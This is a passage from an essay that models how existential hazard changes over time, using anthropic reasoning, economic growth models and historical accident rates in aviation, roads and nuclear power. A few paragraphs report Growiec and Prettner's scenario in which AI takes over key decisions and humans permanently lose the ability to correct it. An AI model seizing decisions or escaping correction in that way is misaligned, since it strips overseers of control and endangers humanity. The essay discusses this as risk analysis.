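Ćirković and colleagues' simplest example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and would leave humanity a 10% chance of surviving. People who exist afterwards will find such an eruption in their past only 1 time in 11, because most such eruptions would leave no survivors. The true chance is 5.5 times that. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so they conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly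 kill everyone. They recommend evidence that doesn't depend on what happened on Earth, such as astronomers' surveys of nearby stars.

If they are right, we learn nothing about the hazard of extinction from the 80 safe years, and the expected hazard should stay at 0.2%. With the wide prior, this raises the chance of catastrophe over the next 1,000 years only from 50% to 55%, but the gap widens as the safe record gets longer.

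Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the effect is irrelevant to estimating risk. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out. The factor of 5.5 applies to what people should expect to find in the record if they already know the true chance, so they can't use it to correct an estimate made by counting eruptions.

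Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so nobody doubts that she can learn from its survival. Humans have the same evidence about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason why they should draw a different conclusion. By the same reasoning, he thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to loosen their bounds on natural extinction. Their correction takes it as given that humans lasted long enough to become scientific observers, but that fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate.

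The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar case with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, and survives the first pull. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive about once in 1,000. Surviving the first pull therefore gives the player a reason to prefer the same gun for the second. One commenter, Jonas Moss, at first argued that the survivor learns nothing.

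The post describes a way to defend the anthropic shadow, but it requires many inhabited planets and a rule that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. Thomas grants that his own analysis also depends on a disputed assumption about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Still, the roulette example is hard to dismiss for anyone who wants probabilities to guide decisions, and it supports treating safe years as ordinary evidence.

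### What would show real adaptation

Thomas's analysis also implies that survivors can trust their count of near misses, the events that could have killed everyone but didn't. Near misses can therefore help distinguish adaptation from a change in the estimate alone. If the hazard is constant but unknown, near misses should be about as common in later decades as in earlier ones, even if the estimate of the hazard has fallen a lot. If protection is stopping dangerous events early, near misses should become rarer.

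Changes in risk can also be detected much sooner from near misses than from catastrophes. Suppose a technology has one near miss a year and 1 in 500 becomes a catastrophe, which gives a hazard of 0.2% a year. If better safeguards halve the rate of near misses, there should be about 10 over the next 20 years instead of 20. If the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer would be only about 1%. The expected number of catastrophes over the same period drops from 0.04 to 0.02, which nobody could detect.

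A lower count could also mean that fewer people are attempting something dangerous, or that governments and companies are hiding more of their accidents. Meanwhile, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe could rise. Direct tests of defences avoid some of these problems. For example, a team could try every year to buy the DNA of a dangerous virus from commercial suppliers. If the same methods succeed less often, the suppliers' checks have improved. If the best current methods also succeed less often, the checks are improving faster than the attackers. The time from the start of an outbreak to its detection also improves only if someone has built better ways to detect outbreaks.

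These measures can also show that a hazard is rising, which a count of safe years cannot. Counting 1962 as another year without a nuclear war slightly lowers the estimated hazard, but a record of near misses would include that year's Cuban Missile Crisis.

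## Why a society might make a technology safer over time

A falling count of near misses would show that protection has improved so far. A model that runs for another 500 years also needs a reason for the improvement to continue, and that reason affects the shape of the hazard curve. Possible reasons are that people invent defences, operators learn from small failures, regulators and insurers spread good practice, and richer societies spend more on safety. Economists have worked out the effect of wealth in the most detail, and have found that it can make the hazard fall exponentially towards zero.

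### Defences, lessons and rules

An invention usually lowers the hazard in one step. For example, more reliable locks on nuclear weapons reduce the chance of an accidental war from the day engineers fit them. Such steps add up to exponential decay only if researchers remove the same proportion of the remaining danger every decade.

In a 2019 draft on growth and existential risk, Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes that a fixed number of researchers adds a smaller proportion to the stock of safety ideas as the stock grows. Exponential progress then needs a research workforce that also grows exponentially. If the workforce stops growing, the stock rises only as a power of time, such as t². In that example, a hazard inversely proportional to the stock would fall as 1/t², which is fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever. If the hazard were instead inversely proportional to the square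 root of the stock, it would fall as 1/t, which is too slow to leave any such chance.

Operators who fix a flaw after each accident make quick progress at first, because the most common flaws usually appear first. Suppose a technology has ten flaws that each cause an incident every 5 years on average, and ten that each cause one every 200 years. Operators permanently fix a flaw the first time it causes an incident, and every incident has the same small chance of becoming a catastrophe. The hazard falls by 96% in the first 20 years, by 49% in the next 20 and by 11% in the 20 after that. A modeller who fitted a constant half-life to the first 20 years would wrongly predict a 96% fall in every later 20-year period.

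This kind of learning also requires small failures to come before large ones. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that failures may not happen in that order with advanced AI. They expect people to lose the ability to interfere with an AI system once it has taken over the important decisions. People would therefore have to give the system the right goals on the first critical try, because they could not learn from a mistake and try again.

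Rules and insurance mostly get more people to use protection that already exists. The hazard therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve, falling slowly while few have adopted a practice, quickly as it becomes normal, and slowly again when only the most reluctant are left. Suppose a practice removes 90% of the hazard at each laboratory that adopts it. When half of the laboratories have adopted it, the hazard is 55% of its starting level, and at 95% adoption it is 14.5%. The 5% that have not adopted it then account for about a third of the remaining hazard. If they adopt it too, the hazard falls to 10% of its starting level and stays there until someone invents a better practice.

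How far the hazard falls depends on whether inspectors can find the laboratories that skip precautions. Insurers can help by charging careless laboratories more, but they set premiums to cover the claims they expect to pay. No insurer would pay a claim for human extinction, so premiums reflect only smaller accidents. Insurance still lowers the existential hazard if the precautions against small accidents also prevent large ones.

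### Why richer people pay more for survival

As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption adds less to their well-being, while an extra year of life becomes more enjoyable. They are therefore willing to give up more consumption to live longer. Aschenbrenner credits the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones with showing in 2007 that this holds under a wide range of standard assumptions about preferences. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones showed that this willingness can lead a society to give up some economic growth for safety.

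The size of the effect depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number γ (gamma). When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit is multiplied by 2^(−γ), so it halves if γ is 1 and falls to about 35% of its previous value if γ is 1.5.

One unit of consumption here is the level at which life is only just worth living. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth 2 years' consumption to someone who consumes 4 units a year, 6 years' consumption at 16 units and 14 at 64. At 2% growth, consumption quadruples about every 70 years. In this example, people value life more relative to consumption as they grow richer, without caring more about future generations.

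Aschenbrenner applied this idea to the survival of humanity. In his draft, the hazard rises with total consumption C, which brings emissions and dangerous technology with it, and falls with total protection P:

h = k · C^a / P^b

Here k sets the overall scale, and a and b measure how strongly the hazard responds to consumption and to protection. If both grow by 1%, the hazard changes by about (a − b)%. Aschenbrenner treats a − b as a measure of how fragile the world is. Suppose society always spends the same share of its resources on safety, and consumption and protection both grow by 3% a year. The hazard then halves every 116 years if a is 0.2 below b, and doubles over the same period if a is 0.2 above b.

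A richer society can prevent that rise by increasing the share it spends on safety. If a is moderately larger than b, the hazard can rise while people are poor and then fall once they are rich enough to want much more safety. If a is much larger than b and new ideas become too hard to find, a catastrophe eventually happens no matter how much society spends.

Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the paper kept this result and suggested that humanity may now be near the top of the curve, with technology that could destroy it but not enough wealth to make it willing to spend enough on safety. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the model ties risk to consumption, although the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. According to *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, he still considers the model the best argument for a time of perils.

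### How the hazard can rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner answered with a new model in their December 2024 version, in which technology raises the hazard directly:

h = k · A^α · x^β

The level of technology, A, is also the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety. Technology grows at a constant rate.

Three conditions on the exponents do much of the work:

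- **α is above 0.** If people keep consuming the same share of what technology allows, progress makes the world more dangerous.
- **β is above α.** If people freeze their consumption and put all the gains from progress into safety, the hazard falls.
- **β is above 1.** The first sacrifices reduce the hazard the most, and later ones achieve less.

With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same. If people keep consumption at its old level, x halves, which cuts the hazard to a quarter of that doubled level, or half the original.

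A planner for the whole world chooses x to get the most well-being over time, and may care little about the distant future. If she cuts consumption by 1%, people lose well-being in proportion to C^(1 − γ), where C is consumption. The hazard falls by β%, and the benefit is that fall multiplied by V, the value she places on humanity's future. She keeps cutting until the two are equal, which happens when

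h = C^(1 − γ) / (β · V)

While people are poor, consumption is too valuable to give up for safety, so they consume everything they can and the hazard rises at α times the growth rate. Once they are rich enough, the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

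The long-run hazard depends on γ. If γ is above 1, there is an upper limit to how good a year of life can be, so V levels off. C^(1 − γ) keeps shrinking as people get richer, and the hazard falls exponentially towards zero. If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as C^(1 − γ) and the hazard settles at a constant level. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls as 1/t. The chance of surviving for ever is therefore positive only if γ is above 1.

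The table applies their formulas to 2% growth, a 2% discount rate, α = 1 and β = 2.

| γ | What a year of life is worth at 4, 16 and 64 units of consumption | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2, 2.1 and 2.8 years' consumption | Settles at 0.2% a year | Zero |
| 1 | 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 years' consumption | Falls as 1/t | Zero |
| 1.5 | 2, 6 and 14 years' consumption | Halves every 173 years | Positive |
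| 2 | 3, 15 and 63 years' consumption | Halves every 104 years | Positive |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Economists infer γ from how people behave at today's levels of wealth, but the result depends on what people will want when they are hundreds of times richer, which nobody can observe yet.

In their simulation, year 0 is 1949 and the present is year 75. The hazard rises from 0.1% a year today to a peak of about 0.18% around year 100. The 65% chance of long-run survival corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.43 from today onwards, of which 0.035 comes before the peak. The half-life of 173 years is so long that more than nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak, when the world is already getting safer.

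Three centuries after the peak, people in the simulation are also sacrificing more than 97% of the consumption their technology would allow. They are still about ten times richer than at the peak, because technology has grown much faster than they have cut back. But if a society stopped cutting back once it had given up half of its potential consumption, the hazard would start rising again as technology grew.

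Growth has to continue as well. If technology eventually grows only as a power of time, the hazard also falls as a power of time. With the simulation's numbers, technology must then grow faster than t⁵ to leave any chance of surviving forever.

One unrealistic feature of the simulation is that nobody spends anything on safety before the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can remove this feature by assuming that the first small expenditures are extremely effective. People then start spending while the hazard is still rising, and the long-run decline stays the same.

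### Why faster progress can lower the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue for faster progress without assuming a planner or any effect of wealth. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, the risk from each level is its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. A stretch of development with a hazard of 0.2% a year adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard if it takes 50 years, and 0.05 if it takes 25. People living through the faster development might see the hazard rise more steeply and conclude that progress was increasing the danger, even though the total risk would be lower.

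This doesn't show that the later stages will be safe. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain whether technology advances quickly or slowly. But if technology stops advancing while the hazard is high, the hazard stays high for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to its state in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to face the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century again.

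The case for faster growth is stronger if a planner chooses more safety as society gets richer, because people then become rich enough to want that safety sooner. The prospect of growth can also lead the planner to reduce the hazard before anyone is richer, because a better future is more worth protecting.

Acceleration raises the risk in several cases. A temporary jump in technology that society later loses adds danger if it comes before the peak, because people live with more dangerous technology for a while and then have to make the same progress again. Speeding up only the dangerous technologies can also raise the risk, because the argument holds only if defences arrive correspondingly sooner.

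Protection may also improve at a rate that does not depend on how fast technology advances. Suppose it multiplies the hazard by a factor proportional to 1/t², where t is time, while the danger from technology grows as t^0.5. The hazard then falls as 1/t^1.5, and long-run survival is possible. If faster progress makes the danger grow as t^1.5 instead, the hazard falls only as 1/t^0.5, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

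If γ is below 1, acceleration can shorten civilisation's expected lifetime even though catastrophe is certain either way. A society that stays at a low level of technology may have a very small constant hazard and last a long time, whereas a fast-growing one soon reaches the higher hazard its planner is willing to accept.

Transition risk complicates this further. In what Jones calls the "Russian roulette" model, each new technology carries its own chance of disaster. Developing the same technologies sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never developing them avoids it. But faster progress raises the total if developing several technologies at once makes each more dangerous.

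For example, suppose that a stretch of development at today's speed adds 0.04 to the cumulative hazard from state risk and 0.01 from transition risk, and that the yearly transition hazard rises with the square of the speed. Doubling the speed halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk, so the total falls from 0.05 to 0.04. At four times today's speed, the total is 0.05 again, and at higher speeds it is greater than today's. At half today's speed, the total is 0.085.

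In their newer version (December 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate with the least risk "may easily be high". They also write, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the trade-off between state and transition risk can make this rate finite, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

If the safest rate of technological progress is above zero, stopping progress for ever is not the safest option. But slowing down still reduces the risk of civilisation collapsing if progress is already faster than that rate. Nobody has shown whether it is, so 2PM, a business newsletter, goes too far in concluding that slowing progress usually makes collapse more likely.

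Commentators have also drawn different lessons from the earlier version. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth brings forward the shift to safety by raising the value people place on life sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes the same argument, but also takes from Jones and Aschenbrenner the view that safety may deserve more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. The two positions are compatible if governments can speed up protective technologies more than dangerous ones.

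### When wealth brings more danger

Growiec and Prettner consider futures in which getting richer does not make people safer. In these futures, AI can do all economically valuable work better than people and has taken over most decisions. If its goals conflict with human welfare, people may die out immediately, or later from a risk that has been building up.

In one version, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and so does the hazard, which makes extinction certain. In another version, the hazard levels off at an upper limit. A constant hazard still makes extinction certain eventually, but it may come much later.

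In an invented example, the annual risk of extinction starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.01 percentage points every year. The chance of extinction within a century is about 50%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is less than 1 in 10²². If the annual risk stops rising at 0.4%, the chance of extinction within a century is about 32%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 2%.

Growiec and Prettner's scenarios differ from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model mainly because of who is in control. The model's planner can always trade consumption for safety, so more wealth buys more protection. In the scenarios, people lose that ability when AI takes over, a loss that Growiec and Prettner expect to be permanent. Later growth makes the economy larger, but nobody can spend the extra wealth on human survival.

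Growiec and Prettner agree that people should be willing to pay a lot for survival. Their planner would spend heavily on safety before AI takes over, and might not build such AI at all if she could not eliminate the risk of extinction. This result can reverse if well-being can grow without limit, because the benefits of a successful outcome might then outweigh the risk. The results of both models therefore depend partly on whether more consumption always makes life better.

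### Whether real societies behave like the planner

In a world with many governments, nobody is in the planner's position. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one commenter objects that fear of being conquered can lead countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. The commenter adds that if countries could solve that problem, they could have high consumption and very low risk.

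Even without hostility, countries that count only their own citizens' lives will do too little to reduce the hazard. Suppose 20 equal countries each contribute a twentieth of it. Each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only a twentieth of the benefit, so it waits until it is much richer before it acts. In a rough calculation with the simulation's other numbers unchanged, the hazard peaks about a century later and is about nine times as high at its peak. The chance of long-run survival drops from 65% to a few per cent. The hazard still eventually halves every 173 years, so a realistic half-life does not guarantee that the total risk is low.

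We can't tell from current spending which of these futures to expect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and most work against smaller disasters. Their simulation predicts very low spending at present, 25 years before the peak, but we would also see very low spending if governments were never going to act.

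The planner also knows how large the hazard is. Real governments have to estimate it, and a long safe record can lower their estimate even if the hazard hasn't changed. They may then spend less on safety at the time when the planner would start to spend more.

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that the hazard responds immediately to spending. In practice, governments may need decades to train inspectors or build systems that detect new diseases. If society in the simulation does nothing for 30 years after the planner would have acted, and then catches up all at once, the chance of survival drops by only one or two percentage points. The loss is larger if protection has to build up gradually from that point, and much larger if it never catches up.

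The most important assumption is that β is greater than α, so that safety spending can more than offset the danger from new technology. Thorstad's objection still applies to this assumption. A ban on a dangerous product works if people can know how to make the product without anyone making it. If any small group with that knowledge can cause a catastrophe, giving up consumption elsewhere may do little to prevent one. If β is no greater than α, people can avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider another way of destroying civilisation.

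Gan notes that nobody has measured how much AI safety research lowers the hazard. Without that measurement, it is hard to choose a value for β. With α = 1 and γ = 1.5, the long-run half-life is 104 years if β is 4, 173 years if β is 2, and 589 years if β is 1.2.

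## What happened to accident rates in older technologies

Airlines, roads and nuclear power stations have accident records that go back decades, so we can measure how fast their risks fell instead of assuming a half-life. If a rate falls exponentially from r₀ to r₁ over T years, its half-life is

0.693 · T / ln(r₀/r₁)

A rate that drops to a quarter of its level in 40 years has a half-life of 20 years. We can calculate a half-life from any two points, but we need data from the years in between to see whether the decline was steady or levelling off.

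### Air travel

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, calculates the death rate for air travel by dividing the number of airline passengers killed worldwide by the number of boardings. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) reports that he prefers this to deaths per flight or per mile because it gives the fraction of passengers who died on their journeys. Deaths per mile would fall if people took longer flights, even if each flight stayed just as dangerous.

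The table uses his figures as reported in newmobility.news' *MIT: ‘risk of dying in a plane crash has halved every decade’* (2024), with half-lives calculated from each period's midpoint.

| Period | One death per | Half-life since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings | – |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 boardings | 9 years |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million boardings | 13 years |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings | 9 years |
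| 2008–17 | 7.9 million boardings | 6 years |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million boardings | 9 years |

The risk of flying fell by 97% in about half a century, with an overall half-life of nine years. The half-life varies from one period to the next but doesn't get steadily longer, so an exponential curve fits well. There is no sign yet of an irreducible level of risk, though Barnett remarks in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* that people might expect one.

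A low floor would be hard to detect, however, because a few large crashes account for most deaths. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, counts seven passengers killed in accidents in 2017, out of four billion. One more crash with 200 deaths would have made that year's death rate about 30 times as high.

Barnett attributes the improvement mainly to technology, such as systems that help pilots avoid collisions, according to newmobility.news. Good practice has also spread between countries. Insurance Journal reports that the more dangerous regions for flying are now safer overall than the leading countries were a few decades ago. Some of the worldwide decline may therefore come from airlines adopting protections that already existed elsewhere, and that source of improvement will end once they have all caught up.

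### Road traffic

In 1949, the British statistician R. J. Smeed published a comparison of road deaths in 20 countries, based on figures for 1938. He found that the number of deaths a year, D, roughly followed the formula

D = 0.0003 · (n · p²)^(1/3)

where n is the number of vehicles and p is the population. Doubling the number of vehicles per person therefore cuts deaths per vehicle by 37%, but raises deaths per person by 26%.

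Smeed's formula does not include laws or car design. One interpretation is that people adapt to traffic as it grows, because drivers get more practice, pedestrians become more careful and governments improve the roads. If so, deaths per vehicle fall exponentially only while car ownership grows exponentially. If vehicles per person grow by 3% a year, deaths per vehicle halve every 35 years. The decline stops when everyone who wants a car has one.

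Later safety measures reduced deaths much further than the formula predicts. Great Britain had about 39 million vehicles and 65 million people in 2019, for which the formula gives about 16,000 deaths. The actual number was about 1,750. Seat belts, drink-driving laws, stronger cars and better emergency care all contributed.

Federal figures show that US road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2014. The rate halved about every 21 years before 1966, when Congress passed a major vehicle safety law, and about every 20 years afterwards. The risk fell at nearly the same pace in both periods, even though the main safety measures changed.

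Then the decline stopped. The American rate stayed near 1.1 for most of the 2010s, rose to almost 1.4 in 2021 and was still about 1.26 in 2023. At its earlier half-life, it would have fallen to about 0.8 by then. The rate seems to have reached a floor above what technology allows, since the British rate in 2019 was less than half the American one. A risk can apparently stop falling for years even when people know how to reduce it.

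### Nuclear power

Nuclear accidents are much rarer, so the half-life depends heavily on which events researchers count. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) count ten accidents between 1959 and 2011 in which at least part of a reactor's core melted. Assuming a constant rate, they estimate one core melt in about 1,500 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

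But five of the ten accidents happened before 1970, when there were few reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fit a model in which the accident rate changes exponentially with the calendar year, and estimate that it fell by 11% a year, halving every six years. The margin of error for that halving time is about four to twelve years.

The 2011 Fukushima accident raises the estimated accident rate by only 8% if the rate is assumed to be constant, because it is one more accident in a long record. It roughly triples the estimate in the model with a steady decline, because that model's estimate for 2010 was very low.

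Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's preferred model gives recent years more weight. Each year reduces the weight of earlier evidence by about 19%, so an accident keeps half its weight after three and a half years and about 1% after 22. The last core melt before Fukushima was in 1989, so by 2010 the old accidents hardly counted. Adding Fukushima multiplies the estimated rate by 44 in the earlier version's table of results, although that version's abstract gives a factor of ten. The abstract of the published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), gives no figure and reports only a larger increase than in the simpler models.

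The higher figure is hard to believe as a measure of danger. For a fleet of 433 reactors, it implies about 0.85 core melts a year immediately after Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists no further core melt up to the end of 2021. The model's estimate would fall again quickly in years without accidents, but the reactors did not become 44 times as dangerous in 2011 and then safe again. The accident revealed a danger that had existed for decades. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that evidence of earlier waves over 10 metres high near Fukushima had been available since the 1980s, and that the operator ignored it.

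The rapid decline in core melts also depends on including experimental reactors. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) exclude them and find four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years, or one in 3,700. The 95% confidence interval runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. Four events are too few to show a trend, so Rose and Sweeting also study smaller accidents.

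In a list of 99 nuclear accidents, the yearly rate per reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, a half-life of about 36 years. But a shorter list of 16 incidents shows no learning after the first 500 reactor-years. The longer list includes over three times as many accidents per reactor-year in the United States as elsewhere. Rose and Sweeting can't tell whether American reactors had more accidents or more of their accidents became public.

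*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) counts accidents costing more than $20 million at nuclear facilities. An exponential curve fitted to the accident rate from 1970 to 2014 halves every 14 years. However, separate curves for the periods before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident fit the data better. Neither shows a statistically significant decline, but the rate drops from about 1% a year per reactor before Chernobyl to 0.4% after it.

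The decline therefore looks more like a single step than a steady decay. In the published version (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), the rate after Chernobyl is roughly stable at about 0.3% per reactor per year, or just over one such accident a year worldwide. This rate is about a fifth of the exponential curve's value for 1970.

One possible reason for this plateau is that nuclear reactors can't operate without major accidents, as Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, see their results as support for this theory. If Perrow is right, the risk has a floor above zero. Another possible reason is that most reactors in use are old designs, in which case newer ones might lower the rate again. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, attribute 95% of the risk to causes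 outside the plant. They calculate that new designs that address these causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide.

Near misses give stronger evidence that reactors became safer. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) take events that could have damaged a reactor's core and estimate how likely each was to do so. Dividing the sum of these probabilities by reactor-years gives an estimated rate of core damage. For American reactors, this rate fell about a hundredfold after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, to less than one in 10,000 reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues attribute the drop to new equipment and to lessons that regulators required operators to apply.

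This method depends on engineers knowing how close each event came to disaster. The American regulator's models missed 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010. The method is also weak on rare external disasters. At Fukushima Daini, a plant near the one that melted down, the same earthquake and tsunami left only one of four external power lines working, and the operators managed to keep control.

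Engineers' models also still predict far fewer major nuclear accidents than the historical record suggests. For a fleet of 400 reactors, the models suggest one major accident every 2,500 years, while past accidents suggest one every 25 years (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*).

### Calendar time or experience

The general formula makes risk fall with time, but people may learn from use instead. A *learning curve* expresses this idea. If N is the total amount of past use, the accident rate per use is

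r = c · N^(−q)

where c sets the scale and q measures how quickly people learn. Each doubling of experience cuts the rate by the same proportion, for example by 20% if q is 0.32.

As long as use doubles every ten years, total experience does too. If each doubling of experience cuts the risk per use by 20%, that risk decays exponentially with a half-life of 31 years. But if use stops growing, each doubling of experience takes twice as long as the one before, and the risk per use falls only as a power of time.

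Each doubling of operating experience in nuclear power now takes longer than the last. Visualizing Energy gives a total of more than 19,000 reactor-years by the end of 2021, with about 450 more each year. At that pace, the next doubling takes about 42 years and the one after it 84. An existential hazard that fell in the same way, with q at 0.32, would fall more slowly than 1/t, so catastrophe would eventually be certain.

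Rose and Sweeting measure experience in reactor-years, while Escobar Rangel and Lévêque use calendar time. Time and experience increased together while the nuclear industry was growing, so it is hard to tell from that period which measure is right. The airline data have the same problem, because passenger numbers grew through most of Barnett's series. The nine-year half-life might therefore lengthen if air travel stopped growing.

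### Risk per use and risk per year

The hazard rate in the general formula is a yearly total, but all the half-lives above are for the risk per boarding, per mile or per reactor. If the risk per use falls at a rate of λ a year and use grows at a rate of g, the yearly total falls at a rate of λ − g, or rises if g is larger than λ.

If boardings grow 5% a year and deaths per boarding halve every nine years, total deaths halve about every 24 years. Four billion boardings a year would lead to about 11,000 deaths at the 1968–77 death rate, compared with about 290 at the 2018–22 rate.

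Between 1921 and 1972, the death rate per mile on American roads fell by more than four-fifths. But the total number of miles driven each year grew to about 23 times its 1921 level, so yearly deaths rose from about 13,000 to nearly 55,000.

The total number of nuclear incidents per year also rose. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) finds an average of 0.55 a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl, and slightly more than two a year since. The number of reactors grew quickly until about 1990, which accounts for at least part of the increase.

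A modeller who applies one of these half-lives to a new technology therefore also needs to forecast how much the technology will be used. If ten times as many laboratories can do a dangerous experiment, each has to become ten times safer to keep the yearly hazard the same.

### Applying the half-lives to an existential hazard

Suppose use stays constant and an existential hazard of 0.2% a year falls as quickly as the accident rates did. If the hazard starts falling immediately and can approach zero, the chance of catastrophe over all time is small in every case.

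| Record | Half-life | Catastrophe over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts, including experimental reactors | 6 years | 1.7% |
| Airline deaths per boarding | 9 years | 2.6% |
| Nuclear accidents costing over $20 million | 14 years | 4.0% |
| American road deaths per mile | 21 years | 5.9% |
| Longer list of nuclear accidents | 36 years | 9.9% |

These half-lives are all shorter than the 50 years used in the earlier example, which gave 13%. Older technologies could therefore support an even more optimistic assumption about the part of the hazard that decays.

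The plateaus matter more over long periods. American road deaths per mile stopped falling at about 5% of their 1921 level. If a hazard starts at 0.2% a year and levels off at 5% of that, or 0.01% a year, the chance of catastrophe within 10,000 years is about 65%. If it levels off at a fifth of its starting level, as the rate of the costlier nuclear accidents did, the chance is 98%. A plateau that has lasted 10 or 30 years may not be permanent, but airline deaths are the only clear case here without one.

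### Fewer accidents, but larger ones

The hazard of a very large disaster depends on the number of accidents and the share of them that grow that large. Safety measures can reduce the number of accidents while that share rises.

For many technologies, the size of accidents follows a *Pareto distribution*. The share of accidents larger than x is

(u/x)^α

where u is the smallest size counted and α describes how fast large accidents become rare. If α is 2, accidents at least ten times as large are a hundredth as common. If α is 0.55, they are still 28% as common. A distribution in which large events remain this common has a *heavy tail*.

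For example, suppose a catastrophe is an accident at least 1,000 times the smallest size counted. With α = 1, one accident in 1,000 is a catastrophe. If α falls to 0.8, the share rises to about one in 250. The number of accidents could then fall by 75% without changing the number of catastrophes.

Wheatley and colleagues think that the costs of nuclear power accidents changed after Three Mile Island. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the later costs have a much heavier tail, with a tail exponent (α) of about 0.55. In the published version of their paper, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

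The median may be lower partly because operators reported more small accidents after 1979. The evidence for a heavier tail is also limited. Reactors had accumulated only about 2,000 reactor-years before 1980, compared with nearly 14,000 between 1980 and 2014. At the later period's rate of two disasters in 14,000 reactor-years, we would expect only about 0.3 disasters before 1980, so it is not surprising that there were none, and the risk of very large accidents may have been there from the start.

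Nuclear safety improved much less clearly for the worst accidents than for ordinary ones. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, depending on the model. In their preprint, the period was 50 years. Neither estimate accounts for any safety improvements made because of Fukushima.

With α below 1, the average cost of an accident is infinite unless there is a maximum possible size. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, a summary published by Scientists for Global Responsibility, puts the expected cost at about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima is the worst possible accident, and about $5.5 billion if the worst possible accident is ten times as costly. The expected cost therefore depends heavily on how much worse than Fukushima an accident could be.

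The largest accidents may even be worse than the tail suggests. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette call them "dragon kings", extreme events from a different process than the smaller ones. In their data, four accidents released far more radiation than a Pareto curve fitted to the others predicts, perhaps because one failure set off others until operators lost control. Their test uses only 15 events, but *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are outliers.

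Heavy tails are common elsewhere too. *Not Normal*, a paper about errors in scientific measurements, cites values of α of about 0.7 for nuclear accidents, 0.6 to 1.3 for spacecraft failures and 1.5 to 2 for power cuts. It also compares nuclear accidents with industrial accidents and oil spills. In all these fields, ordinary accidents can decline for a long time while the risk of the largest ones stays the same.

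### Why other technologies may not follow the same path

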